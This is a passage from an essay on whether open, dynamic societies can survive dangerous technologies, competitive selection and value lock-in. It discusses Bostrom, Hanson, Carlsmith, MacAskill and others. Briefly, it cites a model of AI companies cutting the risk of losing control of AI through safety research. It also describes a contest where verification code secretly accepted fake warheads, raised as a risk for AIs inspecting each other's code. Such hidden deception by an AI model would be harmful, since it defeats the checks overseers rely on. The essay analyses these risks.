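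They give an example in which growth can be fatal. Suppose that safety measures improve with time, however fast technology moves, and cut the danger of any given technology to a quarter each time society's age doubles. If technology becomes less than twice as dangerous over the same period, people may survive forever. If it becomes twice as dangerous or more, a catastrophe is certain. Nielsen fears that the real world is like this, because defending against a new threat usually takes a coordinated effort by all of society, and that effort can go only as fast as institutions do.

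Slowing down might then help, but only if people use the extra time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development plan, some months late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can keep to the plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit without delaying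 development by more than a year.

A society can evidently restrain a particular technology and remain dynamic. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observes that American nuclear regulation did not end economic growth, because other industries kept innovating. But restraining a technology may not make a society any safer. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that the movement against nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so people burned more coal.

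### Rules that hold still

In a reply to Toner, the risk researcher David Manheim objects that even people who want to cooperate may find it harder when technology keeps changing what they can gain by cheating. He agrees with much of her argument, but thinks that Postrel's rules depend on lasting commitments, which people make only if they expect the situation to last, and that very fast change would destroy that expectation.

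Take two countries with an arms treaty. Each gains 3 a year while both keep it and 1 a year if both break it, but a country that breaks it alone gains 5 that year, after which the other stops keeping it too. Let *p* be the chance that the same situation continues for another year. A country does at least as well by keeping the treaty if

3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is at least one half. If new weapons make it more likely than not that next year will be completely different, both countries do better by cheating now. They may not even know what the new gains and losses are, which makes an agreement harder still.

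Manheim connects this with Toffler's worry, in *Future Shock*, that change can come too fast for people and institutions to absorb. Toffler thought that government planners were also too slow, since they treated a forecast of one or two years as long-range. But he didn't think refusing to plan would solve the problem, because that also imposes values on the future, often with worse results. Manheim doesn't want more planners, but he does want people to distinguish between building more of what they understand, such as houses, railways and power stations, and changing the conditions everyone lives under, as nuclear weapons did and as AI smarter than people might. He would make the first much easier, but thinks society as a whole should decide on the second, because otherwise its least cautious members will decide for everyone.

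It is often hard to tell beforehand which inventions will transform society. Manheim's example is the car, which helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from their neighbours. In 1900 it would have looked like a better way to do what horses already did. A rule that required permission for every invention that might transform society would therefore cover many harmless ones and still miss some that mattered. Manheim's argument is stronger for AI, because the companies building it say they expect it to transform nearly everything. Dynamists could accept a collective decision about AI as a narrow exception, much like the veto for people who depend on a river, without giving officials power over inventions in general.

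### Building the defences first

Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential technological development, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build, and encourage research into better ways to detect outbreaks of disease. This approach requires people to be able to tell something about a technology's dangers before they invent it. Often they can, but the designers of Castle Bravo did not foresee how powerful their bomb would be.

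Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a more decentralised version in 2023 called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He emphasised technologies that let people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them, such as cleaner indoor air, software that is harder to hack and better tools for checking what they read. Switzerland's mountains have long helped it resist invaders and govern itself locally, and he hoped technology could give everyone a similar advantage. This fits dynamism well because people who can defend themselves have less need of a ruler to protect them.

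In January 2025 Buterin added a fallback in case defences came too late. Large AI computers would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, which could together cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. Each approval would cover all the machines or none, so that the bodies could not favour their friends. They would still hold very large power, but it would be much narrower than that of Bostrom's global authority.

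The harder problem is that the same knowledge often serves both attack and defence. Nielsen argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of nature does. Quantum mechanics helped people develop computer chips and modern materials, but also nuclear weapons. Researchers who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapy have to learn how viruses evade the immune system, and somebody else could use that knowledge to cause a pandemic. Nielsen therefore doubts that safety features built into AI models will last. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, left viruses that infect people out of the training data for its biological model Evo 2, but it released the model openly, so others can retrain it on those viruses, and some would have good medical reasons to do so.

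Nielsen would rather make the world safer around such tools, as people have done with fire. They use fire-resistant materials, install alarms and enforce building codes rather than trying to invent a match that cannot burn down a house. By 2014, these protections were costing the United States more than $300 billion a year. Companies will pay for some kinds of safety. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in fifty years, partly because an airline immediately loses money and customers after a crash. But markets provide too little safety when the harm takes decades to become clear, as with asbestos, or falls mostly on other people, as when a factory pollutes a river. Nielsen expects many dangers from advanced AI to be of this kind.

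Defences also need some surveillance, at least to show where an attack is starting. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can keep the people doing it from gaining power over everyone else. For example, a company that makes DNA could check an order for dangerous sequences without learning what else the customer is working on, and an inspector could confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way.

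Bostrom doubts that protective technology can always catch up with destructive technology. If destruction remained easier than defence even after people had invented everything useful, building defences first would only delay the danger. People would then need some lasting way to stop every attack wherever they lived, including in any settlements beyond Earth.

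## Would open competition drive out what people value?

Even if an open society survived every dangerous invention, competition could still remove most of what made it worth saving. Suppose two firms employ digital minds, computer programs that think and feel as people do. The workers at one firm spend a tenth of their time on music and friendship. The workers at the other care only about work, so their firm can charge less. That firm wins the customers and makes more copies of its workers, until the musicians can no longer pay for the computers they run on and music disappears without anyone having banned it. Some critics of dynamism fear that competition would remove one valuable thing after another in this way, leaving only agents that care about growth and power.

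### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He challenged the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced some. He suggested that people enjoy jokes, dancing, art and sport partly because these helped their ancestors attract mates and allies by displaying qualities that are hard to fake, such as wit and good health. But an employer who could inspect a digital mind directly would learn nothing more from its jokes. Minds might also hire separate programs for arithmetic and planning instead of having those abilities themselves. In the worst case, the economy would consist of specialised programs trading with one another, none of which felt anything.

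Bostrom concluded that people could avoid this only by taking control of their own evolution, which would require a singleton. If one country taxed its most productive minds to support the musicians, it would fall behind countries that did not. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could ban the most dangerous kinds of mind, or tax them and subsidise the others. He did not think it had to be a world government, since a self-enforcing moral code that everyone shared might be enough. But the singleton would have to exist before the minds that only worked grew too strong to tax.

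### Races nobody wants to run

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the best-known version of the argument. He imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then one farmer switches his off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others copy him one by one until they all earn nothing again, even though they all preferred the lake with the filters.

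Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them just 95 per cent selfish could change the result. In the lake example, whether it does depends on how the farmers use the other 5 per cent. Steve gains $299 a month by switching off his filter and costs the other farmers a total of $999. If he values each dollar they lose at 5 cents, their loss counts as only about $50 to him, so he still switches it off. But if each of the others gives a dollar a month towards catching and fining him, they have $999 a month to do it, and any monthly fine above $299 is enough to make him keep the filter on.

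Alexander thinks four things have kept such races in check: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and agreements. He expects technology to weaken most of them. For instance, a factory that employs machines and sells to machines does not have to please any person. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would limit competition, which puts his view close to Bostrom's.

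### A wildfire in space

Rules would be especially hard to enforce between the stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asks what would happen if colonists with varied values spread through space and each star went to whoever reached it first. If each colony at the leading edge founds two more on average, some colonists can launch their probes earlier, with fewer resources, and still keep up their numbers. They become the new leading edge until others overtake them in the same way. This stops only when each colony at the front founds just one more on average, because its colonists then have no growth left to trade for speed. By that point, the colonists at the front mainly value staying there, whatever their ancestors cared about.

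Hanson compares hurried colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that are slow to yield returns, leaving a great deal for more patient settlers. He mentions slower waves of settlers but does not say what they would do, so it is unclear how bad even this scenario would be for people with other values. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) adds that settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

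### The problem that agreements cannot solve

In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith separated several problems that other writers tend to treat as one. He thinks human workers cannot compete in the long run, because AI will do almost every job better and more cheaply. But human values might still compete, because people could leave the work to AI systems and decide what it is for, just as parents can hire a security guard to protect their children. Engineers may find it harder to make an AI pursue goodness than something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that they succeed, and asks whether good values could still lose.

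Some competition leaves everybody worse off, as on Alexander's lake. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone has a reason to want an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. He thinks it is harder to deal with values that give their holders an advantage in competition.

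His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would rather not waste them, so it would gladly agree with its rivals to slow down. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and its rivals have nothing to offer it in return for stopping. (Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust", because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.)

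Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie, or to use methods that cause suffering. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to reflect while others rush ahead. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks that record is too short to show that they would beat every possible rival.

If such handicaps are real, people would have to stop the dangerous rivals from existing or becoming powerful. A government might forbid anyone to create locust-like minds, or limit space settlement, reproduction and military power. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government with such powers could become totalitarian, or merely stagnate by keeping newcomers out. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good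 deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values.

He allows that a world of power maximizers could have some value. They would probably be very intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and nobody knows whether that kind of intelligence brings consciousness. They might also keep changing and stay varied. But he doubts that kindness to the weak would survive, and thinks the result could be bad enough that people should not simply let it happen.

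### Does selection have enough time?

A small competitive advantage takes a long time to matter. Suppose people who spend some of their wealth on art and leisure own 99 per cent of everything. A rival group owns the rest, spends nothing on art or leisure, and sees its wealth grow 0.1 per cent a year faster. The first group would still own 97 per cent after 1,000 years, but less than half of 1 per cent after 10,000 years.

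But nobody can keep growing for that long at anything like today's pace. At 2 per cent a year, an economy would be about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger after 10,000 years, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once everything worth having has an owner, the rival group can gain only by taking from others.

Selection also needs many generations. In Hanson's model, colonists make short hops from star to star, and each hop gives selection another chance to act. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which takes only a few generations. Covering 10 billion light years takes a billion hops of ten light years each, but only a thousand hops of ten million light years. Digital minds could also copy their goals with almost no errors, like the institution that kept 21 copies of its records, so few would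 develop greedier goals by accident. Selection could still favour whichever group was greediest at the start.

There may not be a single best competitor, either. As Carlsmith points out, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. If different strategies win in different places, several kinds of agent may survive, though this does not guarantee that any of them are good.

Farming may be the best historical example of selection overriding what people wanted. The researcher Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this if they could have decided for all of humanity. Assadi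 admits in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that no memoirs exist from the period to confirm what people wanted.

Life today seems to be evidence against this, since people in rich countries have small families and spend freely on things that give them no competitive advantage. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime" and thinks it will end. People can afford such choices because the economy has been growing faster than the population. Assadi suggests that this could reverse if technology approaches the limits set by physics while digital minds go on copying themselves. Their pay might then fall until it barely covered the cost of running them, leaving them as little to spend on music as the workers at the first firm have.

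### Can good people compete first and enjoy the results later?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with good values can gain as much influence as anyone else with similar resources, because they can copy whatever works. Someone who wants to make people happy could build the same factories and rockets as an AI whose sole goal is to make paperclips, and behave differently only when she decides how to use the resources she has gained.

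Carl Shulman had already applied this idea to space on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined a race between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with rich and happy lives, and "Locusts", who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can send out fast probes first and create the happy lives only once the probes have reached the most distant galaxies. Each probe needs an extra instruction to do this, but the instruction is small compared with the engines, factories and vast library of information the probe has to carry anyway. Shulman guessed that it might slow the Eudaimonians by only a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

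A larger penalty would make an enormous difference. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light years apart and their probes can fly through each other's territory. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *s*, the Locusts eventually surround them and leave them a sphere with a radius of about

5 / *s* light years.

If *s* is a trillionth, the Eudaimonians' sphere has a radius of 5 trillion light years. This is hundreds of times further than anyone could ever travel in an expanding universe, so the Locusts never surround them. If *s* is 1 per cent, the radius is 500 light years, and the Locusts get nearly everything outside the sphere.

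Following an extra instruction is only a small disadvantage, but refusing to burn a galaxy for more speed might be a large one. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as they gained more by arriving sooner than they burned. They would cut back as the unclaimed galaxies ran out, since there would be less left to win. Carlsmith worries that locusts would keep burning resources after this had stopped making sense for anyone else. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore seems reasonable when rivals want resources for some purpose, but doubtful when they want only to expand.

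Hanson agreed with Shulman that people could compete first and use their winnings later, but said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Those traits may be easier to program into a probe than to find in people. If a firm forbids its digital workers to make music until it has beaten every rival, none of them may want to by then.

Probes with fixed instructions would also spread one generation's idea of happiness across the universe, which is the kind of lock-in that dynamists want to avoid. Shulman mentioned that the probes could instead obey orders sent after them. People at home could then keep learning what makes a life happy while the probes travelled, but whoever sent the orders would have enormous power.

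### Is it easier to defend than to attack?

If people need few resources to defend what they own, they can use the rest for things that do not help them compete. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In space, distance might protect people in the same way.

One reader who replied to Carlsmith online thought defence was about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and whoever reached a star first could protect it with a small part of its resources. The reader concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. Both figures are one person's judgement, and the second assumes that locusts would take everything if attack were easier and almost nothing otherwise. The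 reader also acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Carlsmith said he often met people who were confident that defence would win, and that their confidence surprised him.

Defence protects only what people already own, so locusts could still reach unclaimed galaxies first. It would also be useless against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. The collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader put the chance that somebody could cause this at around 40 per cent, a personal judgement based on what better-informed people had said. If somebody could, the universe is vulnerable in much the way Bostrom feared for a single civilisation, and one small group could ruin everyone's galaxies.

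### Too little competition

More recently, Hanson has worried that the world has too little competition between cultures. In essays on what he calls cultural drift, he argues that humanity once had many thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, most of them close to hunger. If a community's customs left it unable to feed or defend itself, it tended to die out or copy its neighbours. Today educated people worldwide share many norms, and wealth and peace allow harmful customs to last. Norms also change faster than they used to, and few independent cultures remain whose success or failure could show which changes were mistakes.

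Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.72 children per woman in 2023, and at that rate each generation would be roughly a third the size of the last. He thinks that isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, may eventually replace today's dominant cultures.

Low birth rates in very different countries fit Hanson's theory, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as contraception and better careers for women. Selection between cultures would favour the cultures that last, and those need not be good. But Hanson seems right that a single worldwide culture could go badly wrong with no other culture left as an alternative.

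This worry is compatible with his earlier one about space. Too little competition lets a culture decline for a long time without correcting itself, while too much leaves people unable to care about anything but winning. A dynamic society would do best somewhere in between, with many separate cultures that can fail without destroying one another. Bostrom's singleton might remove the pressure to sacrifice everything for growth, but it would make cultural drift harder to correct if it also made everyone live alike. Assadi notes Hanson's related concern that a world government without rivals might slowly rot, as old firms and software do.

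### Does anybody choose the result?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and the people living in it may like it, since competition will have shaped their wishes too. Elections and regulated markets do not count as this kind of competition if people set them up for a purpose.

Dynamists should worry about competition in which anyone who tries to correct a bad result loses to those who don't, because people can then see that something has gone wrong but can't fix it without losing. Dynamists have no reason to object to a result merely because nobody planned it. Nobody planned for people to give kidneys to strangers, for example.

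Assadi identifies three things that might prevent this: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them, so the chance that all three are missing is the lowest possible chance of such a future, provided humanity survives and keeps control of AI. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government. If there is none, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no strong agreements, and if there are none of those either, a 50 per cent chance that defence is too weak. The minimum is then

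0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

or 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist before dismissing the danger.

Bostrom might count a strong enough agreement as a singleton, but dynamists have good reason to prefer an agreement that leaves its members independent. Assadi's example is the fishers of Alanya, who shared out their fishing spots without anyone ruling over them. Such agreements may become easier if AI systems can inspect one another's code to see whether they will keep their promises. However, even experts can miss a trick hidden in a program. In 2015, entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, had to write software for checking that countries were dismantling nuclear warheads. The software had to look correct but secretly accept fakes. The winning program could accept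 an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have kept more weapons than it had promised.

World government would be more dangerous for dynamism. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might even find stagnation useful, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Assadi also doubts that people today can do much to prevent an evolutionary future. If competition is strong enough to override what people want, it may also override their attempts to restrain it.

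## Should humanity settle its destination before it goes further?

Suppose an open society survives its own inventions and keeps competition under control. A hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond it, nearly all of them happy. They can do almost anything that harms nobody, wars have stopped, and science advances safely. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this "common-sense utopia". They argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) that it might achieve only a tiny fraction of what humanity could have achieved, though many people would call it a triumph for dynamism. If they are right, it may be a mistake to let people experiment and hope for the best without first working out where they ought to be going.

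### Why a pleasant future might miss the best ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles between extinction and the best feasible future. Extinction counts as 0. The best feasible future, which is about as good as the best of 10,000 ways things might turn out, counts as 1. If someone thinks a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, then common-sense utopia is worth 0.3 to her. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible future.

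They use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that common-sense utopia is already mostly great, because people live the lives they want and it doesn't much matter what they choose. They reply that societies often fail to notice enormous wrongs. Most people since the invention of farming have lived among slavery, the subjugation of women or other cruelties that seemed normal at the time, and people today keep tens of billions of animals in misery.

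A happy future society could make similar mistakes. It might design digital minds never to complain and own them as people now own software. It might fill space with simple, blissful minds when knowledge and friendship matter too, or make the opposite mistake and put all its resources into knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. It might also stay small when a larger population would be better, and fail to notice because nobody misses people who were never born.

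One mistake could ruin most of the future's value if the things that matter multiply instead of adding up. Suppose there are five of them, each scored between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. A society that scores 0.9 on all five gets 0.59. One that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth gets less than 0.07, although its average score is 0.74. If the scores were random and independent, the average future would be worth about 3 per cent of the maximum, and only about one in 1,300 would reach half of it.

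The scores are probably not independent, since people who treat animals well are more likely to treat digital minds well. This correlation would make very good futures more common than the model implies. But *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no score can fall below zero.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument from scale does not depend on this model. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If using twice as many resources well is twice as good, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. They also suspect that the best uses of a galaxy are far better than nearly all the others. Their evidence for this is thin. They quote Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy,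 but they doubt he would have made that trade.

A limit on how good things can get does less than one might expect to show that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of misery gets halfway to an equally distant lower limit. If the limits apply to happiness and misery separately, a civilisation with 10<sup>22</sup> happy star systems and a single miserable one is worth at most half of the maximum. Subtracting the misery from the happiness before applying the limits avoids this. But then, if a civilisation had a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, adding one happy star system would take it halfway to the upper limit.

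So it is hard to accept their way of measuring value without also accepting their conclusion. But the first view, on which value keeps rising with resources, implies that people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and near-certain extinction. Many would reject the view for this reason. Moorhouse conceded in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that measuring futures as a fraction of the best can wrongly make very good ones sound barren. A free and pleasant future would still be an enormous achievement, and the disagreement is over how much people should risk or give up to get a better one.

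### Could people trade their way to a better future?

People might find the best futures if enough of them were looking, just as engineers found the very few ways of shaping metal that produce an aeroplane because they were trying to fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever agree on which futures are best. People agree on a lot today because health and money are useful for almost any purpose, but the futures they want in the long run may be very different.

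Superintelligent advisers would help people reason, but many people would only ask them how to get more of what they already want. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. Even if everyone became very good at pursuing their own interests, they would have little reason to free a useful digital servant or to create happy lives that didn't benefit anyone already alive.

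MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people who want different things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups. For instance, beings who were both blissful and wise would please people who value bliss and people who value wisdom.

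Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example on a smaller scale. Some people want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and others want to leave nature alone. Each side can expect a result worth 50 if they fight for complete control, but gets 60 for certain if they agree to use only the methods that disturb nature least.

Trade helps much less when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two religions that each want every galaxy used to worship their own god have little to offer each other. Goldstein and Salib reply that even these rivals could specialise. One could design better engines while the other learned to turn matter into computers, and both would then get more out of the universe. That is true, but specialising doesn't change how the universe is divided. If value keeps rising with resources and the people with the right values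 own a hundredth of the galaxies, they will still achieve only roughly a hundredth of what was possible, even with better engines.

Some bargaining makes things worse. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care pay him. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the gain from trade. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. And if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values and can bargain on behalf of those values.

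MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent, which is a personal judgement. The arguments partly support dynamists, since a single authority would have nobody to trade with. But they also show that many independent groups are not enough, because those groups would need to make deals they will keep and protect one another from extortion.

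### The long reflection

If people are likely to miss the best futures, they could stop and work out what is good before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill described this "long reflection" in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion of them would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before they settled the stars. In another interview he suggested a million years. He compared 10,000 years, for a civilisation that might last billions of years, to a few minutes of thought before choosing a career. He thought AI systems could offer arguments, but that it would be reckless to tell them to work out what was right and then do it.

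In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a shorter version lasting centuries or more. It would come after humanity becomes safe and before it fulfils its potential. He did not expect everyone to take part, and thought people would keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice in the meantime.

By waiting, humanity would lose access to only a very small share of the galaxies it could reach. Ord estimates that, as the universe expands, roughly one part in five billion of what people could reach becomes unreachable each year. A delay of 10,000 years would therefore put about 0.0002 per cent out of reach.

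It is much harder to see who would make everybody wait. Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, pointed out that many small choices can add up, within a few decades, to a change that would be enormously expensive to reverse, as when whole cities came to depend on cars without anybody deciding that they should. Preventing every change of this kind for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought any body with that much control would deserve the name "world government". He also feared that people would get used to a world that stood still and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

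A reader quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that people would only have to avoid changes that are impossible to reverse, and could still make many that are merely hard to reverse. Another commenter answered that with unlimited resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, sees a problem before the reflection begins. People might need a world government to rule out nuclear war, but whether to create one is the kind of decision they are supposed to reflect on first.

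Goldstein and Salib add an objection from economic growth. They calculate that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. (1.03<sup>200</sup> is closer to 370.) Growth on that scale would transform society before a 200-year reflection ended, so the reflection could prepare people for the transformation only if even modest growth were blocked in the meantime.

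This objection is weaker than Hanson's. The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, and over the same two centuries people changed their minds about slavery and the rights of women. Growth did not stop them from reconsidering their values, and it gave many more of them an education. Goldstein and Salib themselves suggest that liberal societies have been holding a long reflection for centuries, and they ask what supporters of a long reflection want to add.

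Supporters could add a short list of things that nobody may do yet. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries put their territorial claims on hold, and this has lasted for more than sixty years without a world government. Governments could also agree not to claim other star systems for now, while life on Earth went on changing. Such an agreement would be harder to keep, because a galaxy is worth more than Antarctica and nobody could catch a fast probe after it had left. But it would require much less power than stopping every change that is hard to reverse.

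### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which he defines in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Reaching viatopia would be like climbing to higher ground in the wilderness, which helps lost people look around even if they don't know where they should end up. Viatopia need not last long, since superintelligent AI might help people do thousands of years' worth of thinking in a short time.

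In a footnote, he defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of getting the best feasible outcome for certain. He estimates that today's world is at 5 to 10 per cent, so its expected value would have to be at least five times as high to qualify.

MacAskill does not want people to aim straight for a utopia, because past generations were confident about utopias that now look horrible, and people today are unlikely to do better. He likes much about Popper's piecemeal engineering, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", but thinks that solving one problem at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. If superintelligent AI could cure most diseases, for example, someone who tackled the most urgent problem first might rush to build it, while someone aiming for viatopia might slow down to make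 sure people could control it.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid wars. A viatopia should also keep many futures open and arrange public debate so that better arguments win. Speaking to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026, he compared the task to that of the American Constitutional Convention, which set out how people would make decisions but left the decisions to them.

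A dynamist could accept nearly all of this. But the reader David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's example of a teenager suggests an answer, since it is easier to see that she should get a good education than to tell which career will suit her. Wei Dai, another reader, raised a more serious problem. People disagree about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a debate is working. If an authority settled that disagreement, it could decide which values won.

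The formal definition also fits the idea badly. A society with a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction would qualify as a viatopia, but hardly anyone would call it well placed, and MacAskill's own list includes very low risk.

### The case for liberalism forever

Goldstein and Salib think humanity already has the institutions it needs. They argue that democratically governed markets should manage the far future, even after people have settled much of space and live alongside AI systems with interests of their own. They imagine countless planets trading with one another under many layers of government, with looser rules at each wider level. The institutions would need reform, perhaps radical reform, but people would not have to replace them or agree on a destination.

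Goldstein and Salib compare writers such as MacAskill to Karl Marx. Marx saw that early industry was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth, and concluded that only a different kind of society could fix this. He did not foresee that capitalist economies would keep raising wages, or that voters would create welfare states. Goldstein and Salib think a future with far more people, all far richer, would be much better than common-sense utopia, so they are not easygoing liberals in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense. But they think choosing good institutions will do more to bring that future about than trying to describe it.

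One of their arguments for democracy comes from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend on staying in power. If she needs 100 supporters, she can give each $1 million. If she needs ten million, she can give each only $10, so she will probably do better to build a railway they can all use. This is a good reason to expect democracies to look after their voters, but it gives a leader no reason to look after anyone who cannot help keep her in power, such as farm animals, people not yet born or digital minds without a vote. Forethought's essay suggests that a happy society might overlook these same groups.

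Goldstein and Salib's plan for space has a similar weakness. They would let people claim resources there, even on a first-come basis, and then trade. MacAskill fears that a few owners would end up with nearly everything. Goldstein and Salib reply that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, yet neither dominates its industry today. But the American government broke up Standard Oil. Its rivals could also drill new oilfields that it did not own, whereas nobody will be able to claim a new galaxy once every galaxy has an owner.

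Goldstein and Salib call both the long reflection and viatopia "faint-hearted" liberalism, meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. This is a fair criticism of the long reflection, unless its supporters limit it to a few narrow bans. Their case against viatopia relies on an invented example.

### Is their example fair to MacAskill?

In the example, society can take one of two routes. On the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. The group has a 20 per cent chance of success, and would then produce a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of this route is

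0.2 × 50 = 10 per cent.

On the second route, society keeps its markets and democracy and is certain to get 45 per cent. This is four and a half times as good as the first route, but it falls just short of MacAskill's threshold, so only the first route offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib say they are not certain which route a believer in viatopia should choose.

MacAskill would almost certainly choose the second. He defines viatopia, but he doesn't say that people should maximise their chance of reaching it. Forethought's essay says there is "nothing magical" about the 50 per cent line, and that going from 10 to 20 per cent is worth exactly as much as going from 45 to 55. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also reject Bostrom's similar rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome". They object that it treats nearly all futures as either almost worthless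 or almost perfect.

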